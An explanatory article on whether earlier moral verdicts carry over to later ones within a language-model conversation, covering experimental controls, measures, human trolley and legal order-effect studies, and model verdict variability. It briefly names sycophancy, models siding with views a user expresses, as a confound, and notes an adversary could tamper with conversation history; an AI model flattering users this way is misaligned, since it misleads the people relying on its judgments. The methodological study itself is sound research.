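# Do earlier moral verdicts change later ones in the same language model conversation?

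## What carryover is and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give moral judgments when users ask for them. Researchers study those judgments with dilemmas, short stories about a hard choice that end in a question. The model's answer is its verdict, such as "permissible" or "not permissible", or a choice between two actions. A researcher can present each dilemma in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no earlier cases or answers. In ordinary use, earlier answers are often still part of the text when the model produces the next one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) lists some typical settings: an assistant takes a series of questions, an agent evaluates the consequences of its own earlier decisions, or a grader scores one item after another.

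Carryover is any change in a later verdict caused by an earlier case and its verdict in the same conversation. The later verdict can move towards the earlier one (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Some carryover would be unsurprising, since human moral judgments also shift with the order of the scenarios, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes. Asking a model two questions in a row is not enough to establish the size, direction or cause of carryover.

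Two cases from moral philosophy illustrate the problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but they differ in how that person dies, and a thoughtful person might approve of both, of neither, or of the switch alone. If a model gets the switch case first and the footbridge case second, the quantity of interest is how often it approves of pushing the man, where "approval" means answering "permissible".

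### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model has no memory between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means the program sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier text still has to go into the model. OpenAI bills for all the earlier text in a chain of responses as input every time. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the input to each turn contains all the previous history plus the new message, and that the output becomes part of a future input.

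When the model is asked the footbridge question, it receives one long text containing any general instructions (the system prompt), the switch case, the answer to it, and the footbridge case, in that order. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The earlier verdict has no special status in this process. It is part of the text, and it can change the later verdict only by changing the probabilities. This also makes carryover easy to manipulate, because an experimenter can cut, keep or rewrite the earlier text. Experiments with five-step dilemmas do this with three context settings.

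The software draws each token at random, so the same text can produce different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Anthropic sets it to 1.0 by default and warns that even 0.0 does not make answers fully deterministic. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature. "The model approves of pushing the man" is therefore shorthand for saying that the model has some probability of approving, given a particular text. A single conversation is one draw from that probability.

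An experimenter can estimate this probability by running the same conversation many times and counting the answers, or read it directly if the model's output probabilities are available. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, labelled the honest and deceptive options A and B in random order, and read the probabilities of the two letters straight after the scenario. This avoids sampling noise, but it works less well when the model deliberates in writing before it answers. In a sample of deliberations from one model, Gemma 27B, Yuan and colleagues found that the model gave its final recommendation a probability above 0.9 in every case, whichever option it recommended. Most of the uncertainty was in which deliberation the model would write, so the experimenter has to sample many deliberations and count the resulting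 answers to recover the probability.

A second difficulty is that much of the model's reasoning is hidden. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, reasoning arrives in separate blocks before the visible answer, the user sees at most a summary of it, and the program passes the blocks back unchanged in later turns. In 2025, however, Anthropic described its interface as automatically removing earlier reasoning from the history. OpenAI has a setting, on models that support it, that carries reasoning from earlier turns into the next answer. Two experiments can therefore have identical visible conversations even though the model receives the reasoning behind the switch verdict in only one of them. A paper on carryover that does not report whether the model received its earlier reasoning omits part of the treatment.

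### What the switch case can pass on

An earlier case can affect a later verdict through its facts, the verdict word, the stated reason or principle, and a role the model has taken up. An ordinary first answer leaves all four in the conversation. If the later verdict differs from the one given in a fresh context, that comparison does not show which of the four caused the difference, so each has its own control.

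An earlier case can change a later verdict even if the model never judges the earlier one. The switch case sets five lives against one, which might make the footbridge case look like a matter of counting, or might make the push seem worse by comparison. To control for this, the user presents the switch case, asks for something that involves no judgment, such as how many people are on the main track, and then moves on to the footbridge. Any change relative to a fresh context then comes from exposure to the case. This control can fail with models that have hidden reasoning, since such a model can judge the switch case there while its visible answer only counts people.

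A model that has just answered "yes" may become more or less likely to answer "yes" again, whatever the question. To separate this effect from that of the earlier moral approval, the experimenter reverses the answer labels in half of the later questions. Half ask whether pushing the man is permissible and half ask whether it is forbidden, so "yes" means approval in the first half and disapproval in the second. Reversing the labels reverses the word's effect on approval but not the effect of the earlier approval. In an invented example, approving of the switch, rather than disapproving, raises approval of pushing by 40 points when the labels match and by 10 points when they are reversed. If the two effects simply add, the earlier approval accounts for 25 points (the average of 40 and 10) and the word for 15 (half the difference).

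Position also needs to be controlled when the model picks between two listed options. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reversing only the order of the options flipped a baseline model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs on highly ambiguous moral scenarios, and in 6.6% after further training on moral argument. If the approving option always comes first, a model that favours the first position will give the same verdict twice and look consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* therefore presents every pair in both orders. Armstrong averages over two system prompts that list the answer words in opposite orders.

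The reason a model gives for a verdict may matter more than the verdict itself. A model can approve of pulling the switch because five deaths are worse than one, a principle that also favours the push in the footbridge case. It can instead approve because the person on the side track is not a means of stopping the trolley. That principle counts against the push, where the man's body is what stops the trolley. The first verdict is the same in both conversations, but the reasons should move the second verdict in opposite directions, so averaging the results could show no effect.

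The control is to remove the reasons, either by asking for one-word verdicts or by deleting the explanation from the history and keeping the verdict. How well this works depends on how the experimenter asked for the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that put the verdict before the explanation, prompts that put the explanation first, and open requests for advice, from which the researchers infer a verdict afterwards. Open advice contains no separate verdict word to keep, so the control can't be used. When the explanation comes first, the model writes its verdict as a continuation of the explanation, so deleting the explanation leaves a verdict that the model might seldom have given if asked for one word.

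Hidden reasoning further limits the reasons-removed control. Anthropic lists several models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on which thinking cannot be turned off. An experimenter can still remove the reasoning behind the switch verdict, because Anthropic lets programs delete reasoning blocks from the start of the conversation history. But the model can reason again when it considers the footbridge, and it may then produce a new justification for the switch verdict still in the conversation.

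A role is the least tangible of the four. A model that has answered the switch case in the voice of a hard-headed calculator may keep that voice, and a model that a system prompt has cast as a cautious counsellor may stay in that role. To control for this, the experimenter can put the switch verdict in the user's message and attribute it to someone else, such as a colleague who judged the same case. The conversation still contains the facts and the verdict word, but the model has not taken a position that it could maintain. If approval of pushing shifts as much as it does after the model's own verdict, neither a role nor commitment to an earlier answer is needed to explain the shift. The verdict should not be attributed to the user, because that would introduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with views that a user expresses.

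Armstrong found that the role a system prompt assigns can change the direction of carryover, though most of his questions were not moral. He tested 22 models with pairs of yes or no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is dangerous. In the main setting, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey. With one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in 12% of question pairs and less likely in most of the others. When Armstrong changed only the system prompt, so that it described a helpful assistant, a first "yes" made a second more likely in 81% of pairs. He compared the internal workings of six models under both prompts, and this was the only one in which the pattern reversed. The reversal is therefore not a general rule, but it shows that a carryover figure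 measured under one system prompt may not hold for the same model under another.

### The measures

Five numbers are enough to describe carryover from the switch case to the footbridge case. Four are probabilities that the model approves of the push, each in a different kind of conversation. The fifth, q, is the rate at which the model approves of the switch when it answers for itself. The values in the table are invented.

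| Text before the footbridge question | Symbol | Approval of pushing (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh context) | p0 | 0.50 |
| Switch case, approved | pa | 0.70 |
| Switch case, disapproved | pd | 0.30 |
| Switch case, no verdict | px | 0.55 |

Three measures follow from them:

Verdict effect = pa − pd

Exposure effect = px − p0

Total carryover = q·pa + (1 − q)·pd − p0

The verdict effect compares conversations that contain the same two cases but differ in the first answer. A positive value means assimilation, and a negative value means contrast. With the invented numbers, the effect is 0.70 − 0.30, or 40 points. The exposure effect, 5 points here, is the change caused by including the switch case without a verdict on it. Total carryover compares ordinary conversations with a fresh context. It is the relevant measure for someone who only wants to know whether it is safe to put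 several dilemmas in one conversation.

Total carryover can be zero even when the verdict effect is large. If the model approves of the switch half the time (q = 0.5), its approval rate for pushing in ordinary conversations is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50, the same as in a fresh context. The earlier verdict raises or lowers later approval by 20 points, and these shifts cancel in the average. If q is 0.9 instead, approval is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, and total carryover is +16 points, although the verdict effect is unchanged. Two models with equal verdict effects can therefore show quite different total carryover if they approve of the first case at different rates, and so can one model with two different opening cases.

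With 200 conversations in each cell (one row of the table), the standard error of the verdict effect is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200, or about 4.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 31 to 49 points. This is narrow enough to rule out chance, but the estimate applies only to this pair of dilemmas. Another two thousand conversations about trolleys would narrow the interval without showing whether the effect occurs in dilemmas about lying to a patient or reporting a friend. To generalize to other moral dilemmas, the experimenter needs many pairs and has to treat the pair as the unit of analysis. If the true verdict effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points (again an invented figure), ten pairs would leave about 14 points of uncertainty either side of the average, even with unlimited conversations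 for each. For the same reason, Armstrong computes his intervals over the 120 subjects of his questions rather than over the 3,600 question pairs.

His measure, which he calls the coupling, is the formal measure closest to the verdict effect. It is the log-odds of "yes" to the second question after a first answer of "yes", minus the same quantity after a first answer of "no". The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which can be any real number. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 have log-odds of 0.85 and −0.85, so the 40-point verdict effect in the example corresponds to a coupling of 1.69.

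The log-odds and percentage-point scales diverge near probabilities of 0 and 1. When the same coupling of 1.69 is centred on a probability of 0.99, it moves approval between roughly 0.977 and 0.996, less than 2 points. This matters in practice because in about two thirds of the held-out question pairs in Armstrong's instruction-tuned models (the versions trained to follow users' requests), the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of 0.99 or more when it got that question alone. In such cases, an earlier answer can shift the log-odds a good deal and change hardly any verdicts. A study of whether verdicts change should therefore use percentage points. It should also use later dilemmas on which p0 is well away from 0 and 1, because a near-zero result on a dilemma that the model always answers the same way is almost uninformative.

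*B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure similar to total carryover. It asked models the same question in 30 separate conversations and then 30 times in a row within one conversation. The score is an answer's frequency in the separate conversations minus its frequency in the long one, so its sign is the reverse of total carryover's. When the questions asked GPT-4o for an opinion, the share of its most common answer fell from 0.89 in separate conversations to 0.68 in the long one. When they asked for a random choice among four options, the share fell from 0.77 to 0.29. These falls are large and look like contrast. The design applies to moral dilemmas more than the direction of the result does, because a user who asks for a random digit thirty times is plainly inviting variety, whereas a second dilemma is a new question with its own answer. The models are also old by now.

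### Own history and supplied history

Measuring the verdict effect requires some conversations in which the model approved of the switch and some in which it disapproved. The experimenter can use answers that the tested model gave earlier in the conversation (own history), or write earlier answers or conduct into the prompt (supplied history). The interfaces allow both. Anthropic tells programmers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. This still works on newer Claude models that don't accept a prefill, which is text the programmer writes as the opening of the model's next answer.

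Using the model's own earlier answers as the history allows a randomised comparison. If every conversation starts with the same text and the first answer is only a verdict, random sampling alone determines whether it is "permissible" or "not permissible". Comparing the two groups of conversations is then as clean as if a coin toss had assigned them. If the model also writes reasons, the groups differ in those too, so a later difference can't be attributed to the verdict alone. The comparison is also clean only within one pair of dilemmas. When many pairs are pooled, conversations with an approving first verdict will contain a different mix of cases from those with a disapproving one.

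Own history is hard to use because many models give nearly the same verdict every time on a clear case. If a model approves of the switch in 99 conversations out of 100, the experimenter needs about 20,000 conversations to collect 200 in which it disapproved. If it disapproves only once in a million, the experimenter needs about 200 million, which is impractical. Experimenters therefore write the missing verdict into the conversation themselves. Armstrong does this throughout, inserting "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer so that the two conversations differ in exactly one token. He lists the insertion among the limitations of his work.

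Inserting a verdict instead of letting the model generate it may make no difference when the verdict is the one the model usually gives. The output of a model without memory depends only on the text of the conversation. If the model would have answered with the single word "permissible" and no hidden reasoning stays in the record, inserting "permissible" produces the same text and therefore the same probabilities for later answers. Longer inserted answers do change the text, because the experimenter's prose will differ from the model's. A rare verdict is uncharacteristic even when it is one word long, because the model would almost never have given it in that conversation.

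Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models sometimes disown answers that researchers had written into their earlier turns, or drift back towards what they would have answered anyway. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which argues that models recognise and react to their own generations after post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), used a more direct test. Its prompt stated a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of the response and asked the model to judge whether they had. In a carryover experiment, such a reaction would mix with the effect under study. If researchers supply a verdict disapproving of the switch, a model that then disapproves of pushing the man may be following that verdict. A model that approves may be showing contrast, or it may be correcting an answer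 it would not have given.

Hidden reasoning makes it harder to edit an earlier verdict. On Claude Fable 5.1, editing any message invalidates the reasoning blocks that come after it. For accounts created since the end of August 2026, Anthropic's interface by default rejects the request unless the programmer agrees to drop those blocks. In a run of five dilemmas, an experimenter who changes the first verdict therefore loses the model's reasoning on the second, third and fourth. Keeping the reasoning that led to the first verdict would leave an argument for throwing the switch followed by the verdict that throwing it is wrong, but removing it would make the conversation differ from an ordinary one in more than the verdict.

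An easy partial check is to supply the common verdict as well as the rare one, then compare approval of pushing after a supplied "permissible" with approval after the model's own "permissible". A gap between the two measures the effect of inserting the verdict. Finding no gap is reassuring about the common verdict, but it leaves the rare one, which is the main concern, untested.

The right measure also depends on what it is for. With q = 0.99 and the invented values above, total carryover in ordinary conversations is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.30 − 0.50, or almost 20 points, and pd contributes almost nothing to it. A verdict effect measured with supplied history then describes what would happen if the conversation contained a verdict the model almost never gives. This helps show how a model works, or what an adversary could do by tampering with a conversation, but a user who asks about a switch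 and then about a footbridge will hardly ever encounter that situation. To measure the carryover such a user would see, the experimenter doesn't need the formula and can let the model answer both cases in the ordinary way, find the share of answers that approve of pushing, and subtract p0.

### The repeat-run baseline

Many papers report a flip rate, the share of dilemmas whose verdict differs between two conditions. This rate is easy to misread because verdicts also differ between two runs of the same condition. If a model approves of an action with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), since either run can be the one that approves. That is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.9 and about 2% at p = 0.99. If an experimenter asked a hundred dilemmas with p = 0.9 in a fresh context, asked them again after the switch case, and found 18 changed verdicts, that count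 would not be evidence of carryover, because about 18 verdicts would be expected to change between two fresh runs.

The remedy is to run the fresh context twice. The rate of disagreement between the two fresh runs is the repeat-run baseline, and only flips in excess of it can be evidence of carryover. Even with this baseline, the flip rate is a poor measure for contested dilemmas. If approval is 0.50 in a fresh context and 0.70 after the switch case, the chance that a verdict from one condition differs from a verdict from the other is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50. Two fresh runs would give the same figure, so the flip rate misses a 20-point shift. When fresh-context approval, p0, is exactly 0.5, the flip rate misses a shift of any size. The difference in approval detects these shifts and, unlike the flip rate, shows their direction.

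Some experimenters take several samples per dilemma and compare majority votes, which lowers the baseline but doesn't remove it. If a model approves with probability 0.9 on each sample, the majority of three samples approves with probability 0.972, and two such majorities disagree about 5% of the time. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used majorities of three to compare quick answers with answers after reasoning, and found that verdicts flipped in 9% of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Claude and Gemini. The 6% could be almost entirely due to resampling if GPT-5.5's verdicts were typically about 90% stable, or almost entirely due to the change of mode if they were 99% stable. The 1% is easier to interpret, since neither the change of mode nor chance can have changed many verdicts.

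The baseline also differs by verdict. Yuan and colleagues drew five deliberations per dilemma at temperature 1.0 and grouped the dilemmas by the model's initial recommendation. Recommendations to deceive flipped far more often on resampling than recommendations to be honest. They take this as evidence that deceptive answers occupy less stable regions in the model's internal representations, and their other experiments also support this. But grouping by a random first answer produces part of the gap regardless of the representations. If a model recommends honesty with probability 0.9 on some dilemma, a deceptive first answer will flip on the next draw nine times in ten, and an honest one only once in ten.

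The same problem arises when a study of carryover starts from disagreements. Such a study might take the dilemmas on which the model answered "not permissible" in one fresh run, put an approving verdict on the switch case before each of them, and count how many answers change to "permissible". If the model's true approval rate on those dilemmas is 0.9, about nine in ten answers will change even if the switch verdict has no influence. The study should therefore compare the results with answers to the same dilemmas in a second fresh run.

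## How people's moral verdicts depend on the cases they judged before

Psychologists measured carryover in people long before chatbots existed, often using the switch and footbridge cases. In the usual experiment, everyone judges both cases, with half the participants randomly assigned to start with the switch and half with the footbridge. A participant's first answer follows no earlier case, so it corresponds to a model's answer in a fresh context. The total carryover onto a case is approval among people who judged it second minus approval among people who judged it first. Each experiment therefore gives two estimates, one for each case, and with trolley cases they usually differ. People approve of the switch less after judging the footbridge, but judging the switch first hardly changes their verdict on the footbridge.

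The design can't separate the effect of giving a verdict from the effect of exposure, because everyone who reaches the second case has both read and judged the first. Part of what it can't isolate is what research on legal evidence calls "evaluation bias", a bias that comes from making a judgment as opposed to only observing information. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) study this bias in judges, prosecutors, attorneys and laypeople in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, but they look at the order of evidence within a case, not the order of cases.

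### The trolley studies

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people short series of dilemmas in one order or its reverse. They concluded that order mattered in the series that contained only trolley cases, but had no major effect in the two series that mixed different kinds of story.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, later reanalysed these data one dilemma at a time and found order effects in all three series. In the trolley series, order affected ratings of the switch case but not the push. In one of the mixed series, people rated their agreement with throwing the switch at 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5 when it came first, and at 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which five patients live because a healthy person dies. Ratings of the medical cases barely changed. The drop in the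 switch rating has a p-value of about 0.04 and would not be significant after correcting for testing three dilemmas, so Petrinovich and O'Neill's caution about that series was reasonable.

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) used only the switch and footbridge cases. According to Wiegmann and colleagues, 94% of participants accepted throwing the switch when they judged it first and 78% when they judged it after the footbridge case, a total carryover of −16 points. Acceptance of the footbridge push was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Lombrozo (2009) also found that people judged the switch less permissible after the push, but her study of explicit moral commitments had a different purpose and she did not discuss the result further.

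In their own experiment, Wiegmann and colleagues recruited 50 people in Göttingen and put three cases between the push and the switch, so that each case differed only slightly from its neighbours. In every case one death would save three workers. Half the participants started with the push and worked towards the switch, and the other half went the opposite way. They rated each action from 1 to 6 on a computer and couldn't revise earlier ratings. The switch's average rating was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. The push averaged 2.16 in both orders.

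If ratings of 4 or more count as approval, 68% approved of the switch when it came first and 32% when it came last, so the majority verdict reversed. With 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this 36-point drop is roughly 10 to 62 points. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest the effect was larger than in earlier studies because the small steps between cases made it hard to see any case as fundamentally different from the one before. However, they did not vary the step size within one experiment, and their participants had judged four cases before the switch, while Lanteri's had judged one.

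The individual answers also show why a researcher can't measure a verdict effect by sorting people by their first verdict. Of the 17 people who approved of the switch at the start, six later approved of the push, compared with none of the eight who had disapproved of the switch. But overall approval of the push was 24% when it came last and 20% when it came first, which gives little reason to think that judging the switch changed anyone's mind about the push. A more likely explanation for the 35-point difference between the two groups is that some people already thought the number of lives saved should decide both cases. Sorting one model's conversations about a single pair of cases avoids this problem.

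*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) later found the same asymmetry among 162 people recruited online, who judged both cases. Those who judged the push first rated the switch 0.60 standard deviations lower than those who judged the switch first. Ratings of the push did not differ detectably between the two orders.

Training in moral philosophy doesn't seem to reduce order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Their scenarios tested three disputed distinctions: harm as a means or as a side effect, acting or failing to act, and the same conduct with a lucky or an unlucky outcome. Order effects were of similar size in all groups. The order of the scenarios also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed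 afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that verdicts derived from stable principles should not depend on order. If judging cases can change which principles people endorse, a principle stated at the end of a series is poor evidence of what guided the verdicts at the start. Later authors also cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) among the studies in which people rate the switch case lower after the footbridge case.

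### Case order in legal decisions

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) applies the paired-case design from trolley-problem research to legal decisions. In five studies, 1,023 people, the great majority of them laypeople, decided life-or-death cases under the law of England and Wales.

In Study 1, participants acted as a judge deciding whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that his organs could go to two people who would otherwise die. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In Study 2, participants acted as jurors in the murder trial of starving shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In the captain version, all three men drew lots, the captain lost, and he let the others kill him. In the apprentice version, the captain and the mate secretly agreed to kill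 the apprentice and did so while he slept. Study 3 repeated the apprentice case, and its control group judged only that case.

The table gives the share of favourable verdicts, calculated from the counts that Troop and Lagnado report.

| Case and favourable verdict | With no earlier case | After the other case | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis, grant (Study 1) | 61 of 98 (62%) | 39 of 101 (39%) | −24 |
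| Depression, grant (Study 1) | 21 of 101 (21%) | 9 of 98 (9%) | −12 |
| Captain, acquit (Study 2) | 62 of 99 (63%) | 54 of 103 (52%) | −10 |
| Apprentice, acquit (Study 2) | 30 of 103 (29%) | 18 of 99 (18%) | −11 |
| Apprentice, acquit (Study 3) | 30 of 102 (29%) | 8 of 98 (8%) | −21 |

Troop and Lagnado interpret each pair as one case whose verdict is stable and one whose verdict can change. In Study 1, verdicts on the multiple sclerosis case moved towards the verdict on the depression case, which is assimilation and matches the trolley results. In Studies 2 and 3, verdicts on the apprentice case moved away from the more lenient verdict on the captain, which is contrast. They describe contrast as new for paired dilemmas, though it is less surprising given other research on legal judgment. *It's all relative*, a research summary from Palo Alto University, describes participants who were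 more likely to send a case to trial if they had first evaluated cases with weaker evidence. Participants also rated the same parole applicants as more rehabilitated if they had first seen weaker applications.

The claim of stability is based mostly on the rating scales. In Study 2, ratings of how reasonable the defence was fell from 51.5 to 36.2 out of 100 for the apprentice case, but only from 69.3 to 64.4 for the captain case, a drop that chance could explain. The verdicts in the two cases fell by almost the same number of points, and neither drop was statistically significant by itself. In Study 1, the supposedly stable depression case lost 12 points, a significant change (p = 0.029) that moved it away from the verdict on multiple sclerosis. The odds of granting the application fell to about 38% of their earlier value in both the depression and multiple sclerosis cases.

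In every row of the table, the verdict is harsher when the case comes second. A simpler explanation than assimilation or contrast would be that people became stricter after judging any one of these cases. This fits the direction of all five changes, but none of the five studies included an unrelated first case, which would test it. It also can't explain all order effects, because in the trolley studies people don't judge the push more harshly after the switch.

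### Consistency and salience

Most explanations of case order effects appeal to either consistency or salience. On the consistency explanation, someone who has judged one case wants to judge a similar one the same way, perhaps because different verdicts would look biased or careless. Troop and Lagnado point out that the verdict on each case should then move towards the verdict on the other when it comes second. On the salience explanation, the first case draws attention to a feature that also matters in the second but that people would otherwise have overlooked. The effect can then be asymmetric, because people notice the feature in the first case whether or not they have already judged the other. It can also make the second verdict either more or less favourable, depending on whether the feature counts for or against the action.

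The trolley results fit half of the consistency prediction. Verdicts on the switch move towards verdicts on the push, but not the other way round. Defenders of consistency can reply that some verdicts are too clear to change, and 80% of the people who judged only the push for Wiegmann and colleagues disapproved of it. This reply fits their intermediate cases less well. People who saw only the case labelled Trap gave it an average of 3.4, close to the middle of the scale. A different group gave it 3.24 after three more acceptable cases, so its rating did not rise despite having room to. After the push it averaged 2.12. The groups were small (20 to 25 people), but Lanteri's footbridge verdicts also showed almost no change, with acceptance near one half. Those participants may have been evenly split between people firmly on each side.

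Consistency is also a poor explanation for the verdicts on the sailors, since jurors who had been lenient to the captain's killers became stricter with the apprentice's. When Troop and Lagnado asked participants in Study 2 about consistency, only 12% chose the statement that similar legal cases should be treated the same, while 88% preferred to decide each case on its merits. Most (61%) also said that the first case had not influenced them, though people may not notice such influence.

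The asymmetry is easier to explain if people stay consistent with a reason instead of a verdict. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but seldom a permission. Someone who forbids the push may settle on a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to the switch, where an innocent person also dies. Someone who approves of the switch may not form a rule, so nothing carries over to the push. Wiegmann and colleagues offer this as speculation, because their experiment recorded only ratings.

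Salience can easily explain both asymmetry and contrast, but it did badly when Troop and Lagnado tested it directly. If the captain case works by making jurors notice that the sailors could have drawn lots, then telling jurors about lots should have the same effect. In Study 3, a prosecutor mentioned drawing lots in neutral terms, and 75% of jurors convicted, compared with 71% in the control group and 92% after the captain case. In Study 4, students who discussed the apprentice case in groups convicted at the same rate as students who judged it alone (72%).

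Study 5 used a more vivid reminder, the story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving crew drew lots. At least some jurors took in the point, since 37% of those who got the reminder later mentioned a fairer way of choosing the victim, compared with 9% of the others. Conviction rates were 68% and 63%, respectively. With about 100 people in each group, that 5-point difference is compatible with a true effect from −8 to +18 points. The result counts against an effect as large as Study 3's 21 points but not against Study 2's 11 points. The study also tested only one guess about which feature matters. The salience explanation is hard to refute in general because someone can always propose another feature, and for the same reason it predicts little until a researcher names the feature in advance.

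According to Mihailov and colleagues, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) argue that the relevant feature is the causal path people focus on. The footbridge case has one path, in which the push kills the man and his death saves the five. In the switch case, throwing the switch saves the five along one path and kills one person along another. Judging the push draws attention to the path from the action to a death, and people can find a matching path in the switch case. Judging the switch draws attention to a path that saves lives without passing through a death, and the footbridge case has no such path. The theory therefore predicts the asymmetry between the two orders.

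The main alternative to the causal theory is that the push in the footbridge case arouses a strong aversion that lingers while people judge the next case. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the two explanations with a variant in which someone pushes the five people off the track to safety, and the trolley then kills another person further along. If the aversion lingers, people should judge this action more harshly after the footbridge case, but Wiegmann and Waldmann found no order effect, as the causal theory predicts.

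### Whether the effect has to be asymmetric

All of these theories tried to explain an asymmetry. Mihailov and colleagues then found an order effect that ran both ways, using cases in which nobody dies. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five teacups, and someone can divert it towards a single cup. In the other, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. The researchers asked 311 people whether the person should act. Ratings for diverting the train were 0.45 standard deviations lower after the throwing case, and ratings for throwing the cup were 0.27 standard deviations higher after the train case. Both ratings assimilated to the earlier case, as the plain consistency explanation predicts.

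Mihailov and colleagues call the result a puzzle and say it needs replication. They propose that causal paths matter less when the things at stake have no moral status of their own. That would explain why another 333 participants showed no order effect when asked whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking cups. But it doesn't explain why an order effect appeared, in both directions, when participants were asked what the person should do in the same cup cases.

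Perhaps people keep their verdicts consistent whenever neither is firm, and most people are firm about the push. Another experiment by Mihailov and colleagues makes this less likely. They replaced the push with a remote-controlled trapdoor, which made the footbridge case less objectionable and should have made its ratings easier to shift. Those ratings still did not rise detectably when people judged the switch case first. The fall in ratings of the switch case was not significant either, and only the gap between the two cases depended on the order (p = 0.02), so the experiment is weak evidence for any theory. A single pair of teacup cases won't settle the dispute either.

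### Predictions for a model

This research on people does not show that a language model would behave the same way, let alone for the same reasons. A model could show the human pattern without having a reputation to protect or a lingering aversion. But under each explanation, a particular part of the earlier case affects the later verdict, and an experimenter can change that part of a conversation while keeping the rest.

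If the earlier verdict causes the carryover, as the consistency explanation claims, then changing the answer to the switch case from "not permissible" to "permissible" should raise approval of the push, making pa higher than pd in the earlier table. The same should happen with the cases in reverse order, and reading the first case without a verdict should change little. If the facts of the earlier case cause the carryover, the exposure effect should be large and the verdict effect close to zero, since the model reads the same facts whichever answer follows them. Carryover might then appear in only one order, and as either assimilation or contrast.

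If the idea about justification holds for models, a disapproving verdict given with its reason should lower approval of the next case more than the same verdict without a reason, and an approving verdict should have less influence. If models instead become stricter after any dilemma, as the legal verdicts might suggest people do, an unrelated first case should also lower approval.

Nearly all the human studies reverse the order of the cases, but that would not be enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because each could lower approval of pulling the switch when that case comes after the footbridge case.

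An asymmetry in a model's verdicts could also come from the percentage scale. If an earlier approval adds 1 to the log-odds of approving any later case, a case that the model approves of 50% of the time would rise to 73%, but one that it approves of 1% of the time would rise only to about 2.7%. If a model approves of the switch about half the time and the push about 1% of the time, the results will look like the human asymmetry even though the influence on the log-odds is equal.

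Trolley cases are among the most discussed examples in moral philosophy, so a model's training text may well include accounts of how people judge them in each order. The model could then reproduce the human asymmetry by imitating those accounts. Using newly written pairs of cases with the same causal structures would make this less likely.

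## How much model verdicts vary when there is no earlier case

Five experiments from 2026 show how much model verdicts vary when each conversation contains only one dilemma, so none of them measures carryover between dilemmas. A verdict can also change with the wording, the order of arguments or the week of the test. If any of these differs between the fresh context and the longer conversation, an experimenter can mistake its effect for carryover.

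### The same dilemma argued in different orders

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for moral advice. They used 200 dilemmas and four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Half of the dilemmas come from daily life, such as whether to buy cheap sweatshop goods for a charity event, and half are higher-risk situations that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma comes with one reason for acting and one against.

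The simulated user follows a script and ends by asking "So what do I do?", while the model answers freely at every turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores each answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), in steps of 0.25. In a validation sample, its scores matched human scores exactly 86% of the time, and two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

Reversing the order of the two reasons changed the direction of the final advice in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one changed it in 10–24%. On average, the models leaned towards whichever reason the user gave last, but this recency effect was statistically detectable only when the reasons came in separate messages. The effect was 0.39 to 0.51 in log-odds across separate messages and less than 0.1 within a single message. If a model is evenly balanced on a dilemma,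 a shift of 0.5 raises the chance that it gives the advice supported by the last reason from 50% to about 62%.

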